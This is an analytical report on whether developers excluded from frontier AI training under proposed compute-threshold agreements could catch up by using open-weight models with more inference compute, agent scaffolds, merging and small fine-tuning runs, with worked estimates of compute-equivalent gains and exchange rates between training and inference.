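# Can developers barred from frontier training catch up through inference compute, agent scaffolds and model merging?

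## What an excluded developer could still do with a finished model

Proposals for governing advanced AI often start with training, the large computation that produces a new model. Some would require a licence for the biggest training runs, some would reserve them for one project run jointly by several governments, and others would ban them for a time. Training is relatively easy to control because a run at the frontier (the most capable models of the day) takes thousands of specialised, expensive chips, which inspectors can find and count. A finished model is much harder to control because it is a file, and once its developer publishes it, anyone with suitable hardware can copy it, run it and build on it. An excluded developer, meaning a firm or research group outside the permitted projects, could therefore still use published models and several known methods for getting better results from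 them. People disagree about whether that would be enough to catch up, partly because they assume different limits and mean different things by catching up.

### Training, weights and inference

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. It takes in text as tokens, pieces about the length of a short word, and returns a probability for every token that might come next. Training begins with nearly random weights. In the long first stage, pre-training, the developer feeds in text, measures how badly the function predicted each next token, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Post-training follows, usually on much less material, and is still training because it also changes the weights. It includes fine-tuning, in which the developer adjusts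 the weights until the model imitates worked examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely.

A model's weights stop changing when training ends. Running the finished model is called inference. The model produces one token, the software adds it to the text, and the model processes the whole text again to produce the next token.

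The usual measure of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. A rule of thumb puts the training compute C of a language model at

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters that work on each token and D the number of training tokens. Two of the six operations are the multiplication and the addition in which each parameter takes part when a token passes through the model. The other four go into working out how to change that parameter. Inference needs only the first two, so generating a token costs about a third as much as training on one. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network, and for those N counts the active part alone.

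### The limits on offer

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote out a full treaty text with thresholds in FLOP. They work in the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit which expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in human extinction. Under their draft the United States and China would lead a coalition that enforces three limits:

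- Nobody may carry out a training run above 10^24 FLOP, apart from exceptions that the coalition's technical body might grant, for instance for medical or self-driving systems.
- A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, who check that the code uses only techniques from an approved list.
- Nobody may carry out post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Any further training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training, however much it resembles a fresh pre-training run.

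MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the same figures. The separate limit on post-training addresses models that already exist. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025. Many will have open weights, so anyone can download them, and according to the draft's commentary, nobody can feasibly stop people from using those. Large modifications are easier to prevent because they take many chips for a long time.

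The draft would also require owners of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, to place them in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. On optimistic assumptions, they would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so they would be little use for prohibited training. They are more useful for inference. Together they have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and a trillion-parameter model takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. A developer could therefore run one of the largest open models without declaring anything. The monitored facilities could also keep running existing models.

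MIRI's draft would halt frontier training, while other proposals would let one joint project continue. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a single international institution with the sole right to train advanced models, and suggested 10^24 FLOP as the limit for everyone else. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sketches an American-led consortium modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat. Member states would need the consortium's approval for any training run above 10^27 FLOP.

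Forethought's limit of 10^27 is a thousand times higher than the 10^24 limit in MIRI's draft. Under Forethought's limit, an excluded developer could still train new models at a scale that MIRI's draft would forbid worldwide.

### What needs training and what does not

No training limit restricts improvements that leave the model's weights unchanged. A developer can let the model reason longer before it answers, or collect a thousand attempts at one problem and keep the one that passes a verifier, such as a test suite or a proof checker. The developer can also put the model inside a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, a memory and a loop in which to act, or combine the outputs of several models in an ensemble.

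Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives an idea of how much tools can improve a finished model's results. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) reports that, with the same weights, the model scored 30.1% alone and 50.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The tools were search, a code interpreter and web browsing, according to Kimi's launch post. Moonshot made these measurements itself, and search may help less with work where nobody has written down the relevant facts.

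A developer could also use much more inference compute on each problem. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, K2.5 used about 25,000 tokens per problem. With 32 billion active parameters, that comes to roughly 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP, so it would take more than three billion such answers to match the compute used to train the model. Ten thousand attempts of that length at one valuable problem would use less than 1/300,000 of the training compute.

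How much an excluded developer can get from a finished model depends partly on how the model was trained. Moonshot used reinforcement learning to make K2.5 good with tools, and a developer who downloads the model gets the benefit of that work. The developer can also inherit defects from training. The Kimi Team observed that models trained to answer within a tight token budget often fail to benefit from a larger one later, because they keep cutting their reasoning short. Fixing this would probably require more training.

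Model merging produces new weights without training, by combining the weights of two or more models of the same design. The simplest method is to average them. Averaging two models with a trillion parameters each takes a few trillion operations, billions of times fewer than the 10^22 FLOP at which MIRI's monitoring begins. Scher and colleagues define a training run as a computation that optimises a model's parameters by gradients or by some other search or learning method. A plain average optimises nothing, so it seems to fall outside the definition. Trying thousands of mixtures and keeping the best one looks more like a search, although it too could stay far below the compute limits.

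Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count as training, so the limits do apply to them, but only above a certain amount of compute. By the 6 × N × D rule, a developer could use 10^22 FLOP to fine-tune K2.5 on about 52 billion tokens without approval. MIRI's limit for post-training, 10^23 FLOP, allows about 520 billion. (Reinforcement learning also uses compute on the model's practice attempts, and whether that counts depends on how the rules are drafted.) These amounts are plenty for adapting a model to a trade or a language, but far too little for the kind of training that produced K2.5. Moonshot started from a nearly finished version of the earlier Kimi K2 and trained it on some 15 trillion more tokens of text and images. That added training comes to about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, or 29 times MIRI's limit.

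### Which open models are "sub-threshold"

Writers on this subject often call a model sub-threshold without saying which threshold they mean. Three thresholds matter most for this comparison. MIRI's is 10^24 FLOP, the European Union's AI Act places a model in its systemic-risk tier at 10^25, and a since-revoked American executive order required reporting at 10^26.

For K2.5, the rule gives 6 × 32 billion × 30 trillion, or 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP before post-training. The 30 trillion tokens include 15 trillion for Kimi K2 and about as many again for K2.5. For OpenAI's two open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) uses estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of models. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, Scher and colleagues give about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and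 *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi's poster for the machine-learning conference ICML, gives 3.5 × 10^24.

| Open model | Training compute (FLOP) | Source of the figure | Multiple of 10^24 | Multiple of 10^25 | Multiple of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 6 × N × D, from the Kimi Team's numbers | 5.8 | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.9 × 10^24 | Epoch AI, in Ruiloba Portilla | 4.9 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
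| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.5–4 × 10^24 | Caparelli Piochi; Scher and colleagues | 3.5–4 | 0.35–0.4 | 0.04 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.5 × 10^23 | Epoch AI, in Ruiloba Portilla | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

These figures are rough. The estimate for gpt-oss-120b is hard to reconcile with the rule of thumb. The model has only 5.1 billion active parameters, so 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP would correspond to about 160 trillion tokens, more than five times the total for K2.5. Either post-training used a very large share of the compute or the estimate is too high. Even if the estimate is off by a factor of two, this model would still fall between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, as K2.5 and R1 do.

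All four models are therefore below the European and American thresholds, but only gpt-oss-20b is below MIRI's. This matters for the argument that training limits have already failed. Caparelli Piochi's leading example is R1, which matched the reported performance of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 with training compute below the European threshold. That compute was still several times MIRI's limit, which would have prohibited the training. R1 is also not a clean example of what a developer can do with finished weights, because DeepSeek trained the model with reinforcement learning to reason at length.

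Experiments on K2.5, gpt-oss-120b or R1 are therefore weak evidence of what anyone could achieve with a new model trained inside MIRI's limit. They are relevant to rules that set the limit at 10^25 or higher, and to the older open weights that MIRI's agreement would leave in circulation. Those weights would probably be an excluded developer's best starting point for some years, since they were trained with more compute than any new run could lawfully use.

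The finished models would not stay the best forever if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a developer could match K2.5 with a run below 10^24 FLOP in a little over a year and a half. This is a main reason their draft restricts research as well as training. Hausenloy and colleagues identified the same problem in 2023 and proposed lowering the threshold over time.

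### Catching up with what

An excluded developer might want to match a frontier that stands still. Something like this could happen under MIRI's agreement, which stops frontier training for everyone. The strongest closed models would remain in their owners' data centres, and no stronger ones would follow. Outsiders would then need only a one-off gain large enough to close the gap, and they could take as long as they liked to achieve it with better scaffolds and more inference.

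Keeping pace with a moving frontier is much harder, and outsiders would have to do it if a joint project went ahead. Forethought proposes that its consortium fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise take place. A boost that makes up for last year's gap won't make up for next year's unless the boosts keep improving, and the joint project can use them too. Comparing a boosted outsider with an unboosted leader will therefore nearly always make the outsider look closer to the frontier than it is. With tools, K2.5 scores 50.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, 12.7 points above Gemini 3 Pro's 37.5% without tools, which is the best no-tools score the Kimi Team list for a closed rival. With tools, Gemini reaches 45.8%, which cuts the lead to 4.4 points.

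The most important safety question may be whether an excluded developer can reach some fixed level of dangerous capability, such as giving real help with a biological weapon or automating AI research. A developer could fall further behind the frontier every year and still reach that level. Scher and colleagues accept that if a model already exists that could cause catastrophe through inference alone, limits on training are not enough and governments would have to control inference as well. They judged that the models available in August 2025 did not obviously have the ability to advance superintelligence much through inference, but that judgement needs to be revisited with each strong open release.

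Caparelli Piochi argues that extended inference has already separated capability from training compute. The philosopher Toby Ord has warned that enough inference might make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP perform like one trained with 10^27. Ruiloba Portilla, who wrote on a MIRI fellowship but speaks for himself, concludes from benchmark data that the limits remain workable, because the returns to inference diminish and models trained with more compute score higher at any given inference budget. He is less reassuring about another of Ord's arguments, in which a developer uses heavy inference to generate good training data, trains a better model of the same size on it, and repeats the cycle.

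## Estimates of how far inference compute can replace training compute

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), Toby Ord warned that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained with 10^27 if its developer used 10,000 times more compute on each answer. Rules with compute thresholds treat training compute as a stand-in for capability, so that governments can watch a few large models and leave the rest alone. In Ord's example, a model below the European and American thresholds would perform like one well above both.

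The example roughly fits a rule of thumb that Ord gives earlier in the essay:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training compute + 0.7 × orders of inference compute

Under this rule, increasing inference compute by four orders of magnitude is equivalent to increasing training compute by 2.8 orders, which would make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP comparable to one trained with about 6 × 10^26. The rule's factor of 0.7 comes from a wide range, as Ord reads earlier research as showing that ten times more inference often helps as much as 0.5 to 1 order of magnitude more pre-training. With factors of 0.5 and 1, the equivalent training compute would be 10^26 and 10^28 FLOP.

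No developer could serve millions of customers using 10,000 times the normal compute per answer, but an excluded developer may not want to serve that many. Chips that could produce 10,000 ordinary answers in a day would produce one answer at this higher level, which may be enough to prove a theorem or find a flaw in a program. Ord expects inference to help most with tasks like these, where someone can check the result objectively or where a person would have to think for a long time.

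The main obstacle he named is that many ways of using more inference reach a plateau, beyond which more inference doesn't improve performance. He doubted that anyone could make good use of 100,000 times the usual inference on a GPT-4-level model. He thought the plateaus were moving, and cited a test on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, in which OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as the smaller o1-mini. Scores rose from around 10% to between 76% and 88%. But o1-mini and o3 are different models, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from inference and how much from whatever training OpenAI did in between.

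Ord earlier wrote that a shift to heavy inference would lower the importance of open-weight models, because users would have to pay for most of the capability themselves each time they ran one. In October, Ord (2025) restated this a little more cautiously in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, writing that the shift would "somewhat" lower their importance.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Ord's rule needs some way to express a boost in units of training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, had proposed one, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose that a model trained with compute C scores 40% on a test, and 50% once its developer has given it a new tool. The researcher works out how much training compute, C′, a model without the tool would have needed to score 50%. Then

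compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

and a gain of 5 means that the tool did as much for the score as five times the training compute.

Davidson and colleagues sorted the methods they studied into five types and called them all post-training enhancements. The name is slightly confusing, because some of these methods involve fine-tuning and so count as post-training themselves. One example of each type:

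| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Inference cost, as a multiple of normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Prompting | Chain of thought, which means asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
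| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that hands sub-tasks to copies of itself and can learn from its mistakes | Over 10 on HumanEval, a programming test | None | About 80 |
| Choosing among solutions | A fine-tuned verifier picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on mathematical word problems | About 0.05% | 200 |
| Data | Fine-tuning a small model on explanations written by a larger one | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | About 2.5% | 1 |

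Most of the methods had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Fine-tuning, where a method needed it, typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. For Kimi K2.5, 1% would be about 5.8 × 10^22 FLOP. MIRI's draft agreement would allow a run of that size if inspectors approved it. A run that used only 0.1%, as Toolformer's did, would not need approval.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and drew these numbers from other people's papers. They usually looked for a small model with the enhancement that beat a larger one without it. In the verifier example, a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with a verifier beat the 175-billion-parameter version without one. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the verifier's gain was equivalent to more than a 26-fold increase in training compute.

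This method works only if the larger model is a fair basis for comparison. The estimate for chain of thought uses Google's PaLM, whose largest version had too little training data for its size. A better-trained version would have scored higher and made the gain look smaller, and Davidson and colleagues did get much lower figures with other models. The choice of test matters even more. Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google fine-tuned on scientific papers, had an estimated gain from majority voting of 6 on one mathematics benchmark and 1,200,000 on another. In majority voting, the model answers many times and submits its most common answer. Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high. A huge gain can mean only that extra training does little to raise the score on that test. The measure is meaningless for some agent tasks, such as those that require opening a web page,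 because a language model without tools cannot do them however much it is trained.

SaferAI, an organisation that works on risk assessment for AI models, wanted to know how far an open or stolen model would improve as people found better ways to use it. An excluded developer is in much the same position, with fixed weights and improving methods. Lifland, Becker and Campos (2024), in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, took the estimates of Davidson and colleagues, added newer methods and reduced many of the gains to allow for tasks on which a method would not help. To combine the five types they ranked them by size, counted the largest gain in full and discounted each of the others more heavily:

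total gain = C₀ × C₁^0.6 × C₂^0.36 × C₃^0.216 × C₄^0.13

Here C₀ is the largest gain and C₄ the smallest, and each exponent is 0.6 times the one before. They acknowledge that 0.6 is a guess, and they considered 0.3 and 0.8 defensible too. Their latest totals for the five types are 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16, which give a combined gain of about 45,000 with 0.6, about 1,200 with 0.3 and about 2.4 million with 0.8. The total for data also contains an unexplained jump from 30 to 134, at a step that by their own reckoning should have added nothing.

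The gain of 45,000 is measured from a raw model with no instruction training, no worked examples in its prompt and no step-by-step reasoning. Developers now build much of this in before they release a model, so an excluded developer who downloads one cannot get the same gain again. The figure therefore does not imply that a downloaded model trained with 10^24 FLOP could equal one trained with more than 10^28 FLOP, which is far beyond anything that existed in 2024.

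Lifland and colleagues also fitted a trend in which the combined gain grows by about one order of magnitude a year, with a range of 0.6 to 1.6 orders depending on the constant. They did not hold inference compute fixed, so part of the rise reflects people using more of it per answer. They found only one good test of how well methods combine. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, one scaffold had a gain of about 4 and another about 400, and together they reached about 1,850, slightly more than the product of the two. Lifland and colleagues still expected diminishing returns and a ceiling on many tasks. They wrote that practically nothing added to GPT-2 after training would make it match GPT-4 at competitive programming. They recommended that future work measure performance directly and rely less on compute-equivalent gain.

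### The exchange rate

A compute-equivalent gain also leaves out the compute needed to run the enhancement. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) plots training compute on one axis and compute per inference on the other, with curves connecting points of equal performance. Ruiloba Portilla describes these curves as L-shaped. Near the corner of the L, a developer can train less and compensate with more inference. On the vertical arm, the model has had so little training that more inference no longer helps, and on the horizontal arm, more training no longer saves inference. Villalobos and Atkinson end the useful range where the marginal exchange rate reaches six to one.

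Their estimates depend on the kind of task:

| Kind of task | Extra inference compute | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that need no special facts or skills | 1–2 orders of magnitude | About 1 order |
| Tasks with step-by-step reasoning, or that split into easier parts | 2–3 orders | About 2 orders |
| Tasks with cheap checking and room for many attempts | 5–6 orders | 3–4 orders |

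Ord's example requires replacing three orders of magnitude of training compute. By these estimates, a single method could replace that much only where answers are easy to check, and Villalobos and Atkinson had seen this only in coding and formal mathematics. Combining methods might save two or three orders of magnitude on other tasks, but they expected methods that work in similar ways to interfere with each other. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* likewise describes trading inference compute for training compute as possible only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude.

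The figures for tasks with easily checked answers rest mainly on AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that writes many candidate programs for each problem. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that if AlphaCode can submit any number of programs and needs only one to be correct, six orders of magnitude more inference compute could replace three orders of magnitude of training compute. If it can submit only ten, it has to guess which programs are correct, and the limit falls to about 1.45 orders of magnitude of inference compute for one of training compute. They had low confidence in the larger figure because they had extrapolated over twice the range of their data, and because extra samples eventually stopped helping on an easier set of mathematics problems.

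The pattern was different in programs that play the board game Hex and search through possible moves before each turn. Weak players needed about 1.6 orders of magnitude more search compute to make up for one order of magnitude less training compute. Close to perfect play, the trade was much better, with 1.1 orders of magnitude of search replacing 1.6 of training. At perfect play, no trade was possible, because only one combination of training and search was efficient enough to be worth using. So an exchange rate measured at one level of skill may not hold at another.

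These rates are not directly comparable with Ord's because the baselines differ. Villalobos and Atkinson measure the extra inference against what the larger model would have used, while Ord measures it against the smaller model's normal use, which takes less compute. The standard way to get the most from a training budget is to increase parameters and training tokens at the same rate, so the number of parameters grows with the square root of training compute. A model trained with ten times the compute therefore has about 3.2 times the parameters and uses about 3.2 times the compute for each token it produces.

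The smaller model therefore normally uses half an order of magnitude less inference compute than the larger one. At a rate of 1 to 2 orders of inference per order of training, its developer has to raise inference 1.5 to 2.5 orders above the model's own normal level to replace one order of training. Each order of inference is then worth 0.4 to 0.67 orders of training, so Ord's 0.7 is slightly high. If the rate held throughout, his ten-thousandfold boost would make a 10^24 model equivalent to one trained with between 4 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^26. Villalobos and Atkinson expected it to hold for only about one order of training on most language tasks, which would limit the model to the equivalent of about 10^25.

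In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) use these rates to advise regulators to count heavy inference towards the compute thresholds. They write that 2 to 3 orders of magnitude of extra inference compute usually save about 2 orders of magnitude of training compute, and that in mathematics and coding 5 to 6 orders save 3 to 4. The first figure is the 2023 estimate for tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning, but by writing "usually" they extend it to tasks in general.

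The paper's worked example miscounts the increase in inference compute. In the example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally uses around 10^11 FLOP of inference, and a developer uses 10^15 instead. The paper counts this as three extra orders of magnitude, worth about two orders of training compute, and treats the model as if it had taken 10^26 FLOP to train. But going from 10^11 to 10^15 is four orders. (Earlier, the paper correctly counts 10^11 to 10^14 as three.) Outside mathematics and coding, the paper predicts that gains will level off after two or three orders, so the fourth would add little and 10^26 would still be about right. In mathematics and coding, four orders at the paper's rate would be worth about 2.5 orders of training compute, which would put the model at roughly 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The model crosses the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in either case.

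The example's baseline is a bigger problem. It treats about 10^11 FLOP as the normal compute for a whole request, but a model of that size uses about that much to produce one token. Against that baseline, Kimi K2.5's ordinary answers to AIME problems, which use about 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP each, would already count as four extra orders of magnitude of inference compute.

The agreement between these sources is also weaker evidence than it looks. Ord's rates and those of Pistillo and Villalobos come largely from the 2023 analysis, and Pablo Villalobos is an author of that analysis, of the paper on loopholes and of the paper on compute-equivalent gain. Pistillo and Villalobos do show some data from 2024, in which a thousandfold increase in inference on a coding benchmark was equivalent to a more than hundredfold increase in training compute. The other rates come from models from 2023 or earlier, most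 of which gave short answers. Villalobos and Atkinson thought that companies were keeping inference low to save money and so had plenty of room to increase it. A model that already reasons for thousands of tokens has probably used up some of that room.

### What benchmark runs up to 2026 show

Ruiloba Portilla used data on models that do reason at length. He matched benchmark results from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and records how many tokens they use, with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The main analysis covers four tests: GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions), AIME 2025, Humanity's Last Exam and a test of reasoning over long documents. He sorted the runs into eight bands by tokens used and averaged the ten best scores in each band. He then repeated this within bands of training compute, each half an order of magnitude wide.

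In every half-year of releases he examined, scores rose with the number of tokens and then levelled off. Models with more training compute scored higher at every token count. Over time, scores at a given token count rose, and on most tests the best scores came at increasingly large token counts, though the gain from each tenfold increase in tokens showed no steady trend. An excluded developer with old weights would not automatically get the higher scores, since much of the improvement may come from better training of newer models.

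He takes his main exchange rate from GPQA Diamond. To score 70%, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens for the whole test, and models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla reports the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude and considers it in line with Villalobos and Atkinson. His two numbers give a smaller one:

1,600,000 / 111,300 ≈ 14.4 ≈ 10^1.16

The ratio is about 1.2 orders. (Perhaps the factor of 14 turned into 1.4 somewhere along the way.)

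It is also a ratio of tokens, and the two groups of models do not pay the same for a token. As Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* explains, at short context lengths the compute for each token is proportional to the size of the model. If both groups followed the standard recipe, the models with a tenth of the training compute would have about a third of the parameters, and their tokens would cost about a third as much:

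14.4 / √10 ≈ 4.5 ≈ 10^0.66

So the smaller models would have matched the larger ones with only about 4.5 times the inference compute. Real models depart from the recipe, sometimes by a lot. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times the training compute of gpt-oss-20b, but it has only 1.4 times as many active parameters. If the models in the GPQA comparison differed in size by that ratio, the smaller ones would have needed about 10 times the inference compute. Both results imply that replacing training compute takes less inference compute than Ruiloba Portilla reports. The factor of 10 is at the bottom of Villalobos and Atkinson's range of 1 to 2 orders of magnitude, and the factor of 4.5 is below it.

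This estimate comes from one score on one test, and the bands are so wide that a model in the lower one could have had anywhere from a third to a thirtieth of the training compute of a model in the upper one. But if the estimate is even roughly right, cost would not be the main obstacle for an excluded developer, who could easily afford five or ten times more compute per question on a small number of important problems. The plateau is a more serious obstacle, because the weaker model may fall short of the stronger one's score however much the developer spends.

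The two gpt-oss models give a cleaner comparison, since one company released both on the same day and users can set how long each one reasons. The larger model scored higher on every benchmark at every token budget. It also generally gained more from longer reasoning on the harder benchmarks. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as many points as the smaller one from a tenfold increase in tokens. The smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, where a model handles simulated customer-service cases with tools.

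Ruiloba Portilla's gpt-oss results suggest that inference replaces training less effectively on harder tasks for anyone who has only the smaller model, because longer reasoning widened the gap between the two models on the harder tests. He writes at one point, however, that inference replaces training most effectively on harder and longer tasks. Each of these slopes comes from just two settings, low and high effort, so the exact ratios don't deserve much trust. We also don't know how much of the difference comes from training compute, because the larger model has more room to store facts, with 117 billion total parameters compared with 21 billion, and the estimate of its training compute is doubtful.

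Apart from this pair, the analysis compares different models, so its correlations cannot show what would happen if the same model were given more inference compute. Models with more training compute also tend to come from richer companies, which can afford better data and more reinforcement learning, and either could explain part of their lead. The plateaus are ambiguous because the ten best runs in one token band may come from different models than the ten best in the next. A flat curve may therefore mean only that the models that use the most tokens are not the most capable. Scores also cannot exceed 100%, so any test that the best models nearly solve will produce a plateau regardless of the effect of inference compute.

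Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that his data are limited, that the tests lean towards science and mathematics, and that training compute is estimated for most closed models. He also notes that his method does not capture repeated sampling with a verifier. That is the only case in which Villalobos and Atkinson found savings of three orders of magnitude or more, so the plateaus he found don't show whether Ord's example could work there.

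### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1, Caparelli Piochi's example, matched o1's reported results with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training. This seems to fit what Ord described, but R1's long reasoning comes from reinforcement learning as well as inference, so comparing it with o1 does not isolate the effect of inference. That would require scores for the same weights at different amounts of inference.

The comparison between R1 and o1 also involves heavy inference on both sides, because both are reasoning models. If R1 matched o1, DeepSeek may have trained more efficiently, or o1 may have needed less training compute than people assumed. OpenAI has not published o1's training compute, so nobody outside the company can say how much less R1 used, or whether inference made up for any of the difference.

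Comparing reasoning models with non-reasoning models of similar scale gives a rough estimate. Ruiloba Portilla cites a compute-equivalent gain of 10 on GPQA, a mock AIME and a mathematics benchmark. Applied to R1, this would make it comparable to an ordinary model trained with 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. R1 would then perform like a model above a 10^25 threshold despite being trained with less compute than that, but the gain is only one order of magnitude, and Ord's example requires three. The estimate also combines the effects of reinforcement learning and longer answers. An excluded developer can get both by downloading R1, but doing the same for a newer base model would take another round of training, which a limit on post-training might prevent.

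### Smaller models trained for longer

A developer who expects to use a lot of inference has reason to train a smaller model on more text. The standard recipe, which DeepMind worked out for a model called Chinchilla, uses roughly 20 training tokens per parameter. It gives the best model for a given amount of training compute but ignores the compute needed to run it afterwards. Sardana and colleagues (2024) included inference compute in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*. In their example, a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects to process 2 trillion tokens over the model's lifetime. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on more text can reach the same quality. It takes more compute to train but less to run, which saves 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP overall, or 17%.

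People call this overtraining, and by 2026 it had become normal. Ruiloba Portilla found that model size has halved about every 15 months relative to what the recipe recommends, while the amount of training text has grown. Kimi K2.5 is a strong example. For its 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, the recipe recommends about 220 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. Moonshot used 32 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens, so K2.5 needs about a seventh as much compute to produce each token. The comparison is loose because the recipe assumes that every parameter works on every token, which is not true of K2.5. Anyone who downloads K2.5 can make about seven times as many attempts at a problem as they could with a model of the recommended size, for the same compute.

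A developer who may still train new models below a threshold has the same choice. With 10^24 FLOP, the recipe gives about 91 billion parameters and 1.8 trillion tokens. The developer could instead train 30 billion parameters on 5.6 trillion tokens. The smaller model would probably do slightly worse on a single attempt, but it could make three attempts with the compute the larger model uses for one. That is a good trade wherever a verifier can pick out the right answer. A training limit does not discourage this, because both models use the same training compute.

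Lower running costs also weaken Ord's point that users of open models would have to pay heavily for inference. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* responds that the price of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of running Artificial Analysis's main set of tests at a given score falls by a median factor of 73 a year, or 27 with a different weighting that excludes one distorted series. Part of this fall comes from cheaper hardware, which also makes older models cheaper to run. Another part comes from new, smaller models, which benefit an excluded developer only if someone trains them and releases the weights.

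Models cannot keep shrinking without losing the ability to do some tasks. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that overtraining could cut inference compute by about 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five, but would require 1.2 orders of magnitude more training compute. Ruiloba Portilla also cites work by Huang and colleagues, who found a critical size below which a model fails to learn rare and complex tasks even with unlimited data, because the common tasks take up its capacity. A developer who wanted help with one of those rare tasks could make a great many low-compute attempts with such a model and still not get a correct answer.

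## Experiments with repeated sampling and search on open models

Ruiloba Portilla's benchmark data left out repeated sampling with a verifier, the most promising case for replacing training compute with inference compute. Since 2024, several groups have tested it directly by using far more compute per problem on an open model with its weights unchanged.

### Ways to spend more on one problem

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to let a reasoning model write out more of its working before it answers. A developer can raise the limit on the length of the reasoning or, when the model stops, add an instruction to continue, which is called budget forcing. All the extra compute goes into a single attempt, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it.

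Majority voting samples many answers to the same question and takes the most common one. The answers differ because the software picks each token with some randomness. The method needs no verifier, but the answers must be short enough to compare exactly, such as a number or a letter. It fails whenever one wrong answer comes up more often than the right one.

In best-of-n, a verifier selects the answer instead. The verifier can be a test suite, a proof checker or a model prompted to score each attempt. This can work even when correct answers are very rare among the attempts, as long as the verifier identifies one.

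Beam search and tree search work on unfinished answers. Beam search extends a fixed number of partial answers, then keeps only the versions that the model rates as most probable. Tree search usually relies on a verifier to score partial answers, and it can return to a branch it abandoned earlier. In refinement, which has become common for proofs, a verifier critiques a complete but flawed attempt, and the model uses the critique to write a better one.

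### What more attempts can do

If every attempt has the same chance p of being right, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Researchers use the term coverage, or pass@k, for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average, a single attempt will almost certainly fail. With 5,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99%.

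On a real test p varies from question to question, so putting the average into the formula overestimates coverage. In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) measured coverage for GLM-4.5, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 100 questions from BrowseComp, a test whose answers are hard to find on the web. GLM-4.5 answered 16% of the questions correctly with one attempt, and 67% at least once in 32 attempts. If p had been 16% for every question, 32 attempts would have covered 99.6%. The model had a fair chance on some questions and little or none on about a third.

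### Why selection decides the outcome

Coverage counts a problem as solved if the right answer is anywhere in the pile, but the developer still has to pick it out. Suppose a verifier accepts a share a of the right answers and a share f of the wrong ones. Among the answers it accepts, the share that are right is

a × p / (a × p + f × (1 − p))

Keep p at 0.1%, and suppose that the verifier accepts every right answer and only 1% of wrong ones:

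0.001 / (0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 9%

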